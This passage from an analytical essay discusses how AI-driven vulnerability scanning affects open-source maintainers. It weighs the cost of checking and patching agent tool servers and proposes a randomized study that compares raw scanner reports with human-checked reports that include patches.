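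Slow releases are also more dangerous when flaws are easier to find. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, leaving less time to patch it. A fix in a project's public code is one such clue. Bressers's podcast episode *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026) discusses research into fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version. Searching for these gaps used to be very hard but is now easy, and attackers can do it too. The 41 unreleased fixes in GitHub's pilot may have created gaps of this kind.

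The second view fits the current evidence better. AI has made finding flaws cheap, but checking reports, merging fixes and publishing releases still depend on a small number of people. The capacity estimate partly supports the first view, though. If scanning, checking and fixing 10,000 tool servers costs a few million dollars, that is little compared with what AI companies already spend on open-source security. The harder part would be finding people with authority to publish the fixes, especially for abandoned servers.

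### What evidence would decide it

The disagreement is about what happens after a scan, which researchers could test on agent software. Afsar has published the outcome for every server in the random sample, including the 195 that started. A funder could scan those 195 and randomly split the ones with flaws into two groups. Maintainers in one group would receive the scanner's raw reports, while the others would receive reports that a person had checked, with a tested patch.

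If each server took two person-days to check, checking 100 of them would cost at most about $230,000, the price of 11 or 12 Alpha-Omega audits. The scan would probably find serious flaws in only a minority of the servers, so the researchers might need a larger sample to get a clear answer.

They should measure the hours maintainers spend on each report, the share of flaws fixed within 90 days and the share whose fixes reach a release. They should also estimate how many users move to the fixed version, using npm's download counts by version as a rough guide. If maintainers who got raw reports released nearly as many fixes as the other group, with little extra work, then cheap AI testing would have solved most of the problem. If they left their reports unanswered while the other group released patches, funders would do better to pay for checking and repair than for more scans.

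A second scan of the same servers six months later would show whether the benefit lasts. According to Steinberger, reports about OpenClaw fell as its maintainers hardened the software, and the same could happen with small servers that rarely change. But if updates add flaws as fast as maintainers fix them, someone will have to keep paying as long as people use the software.
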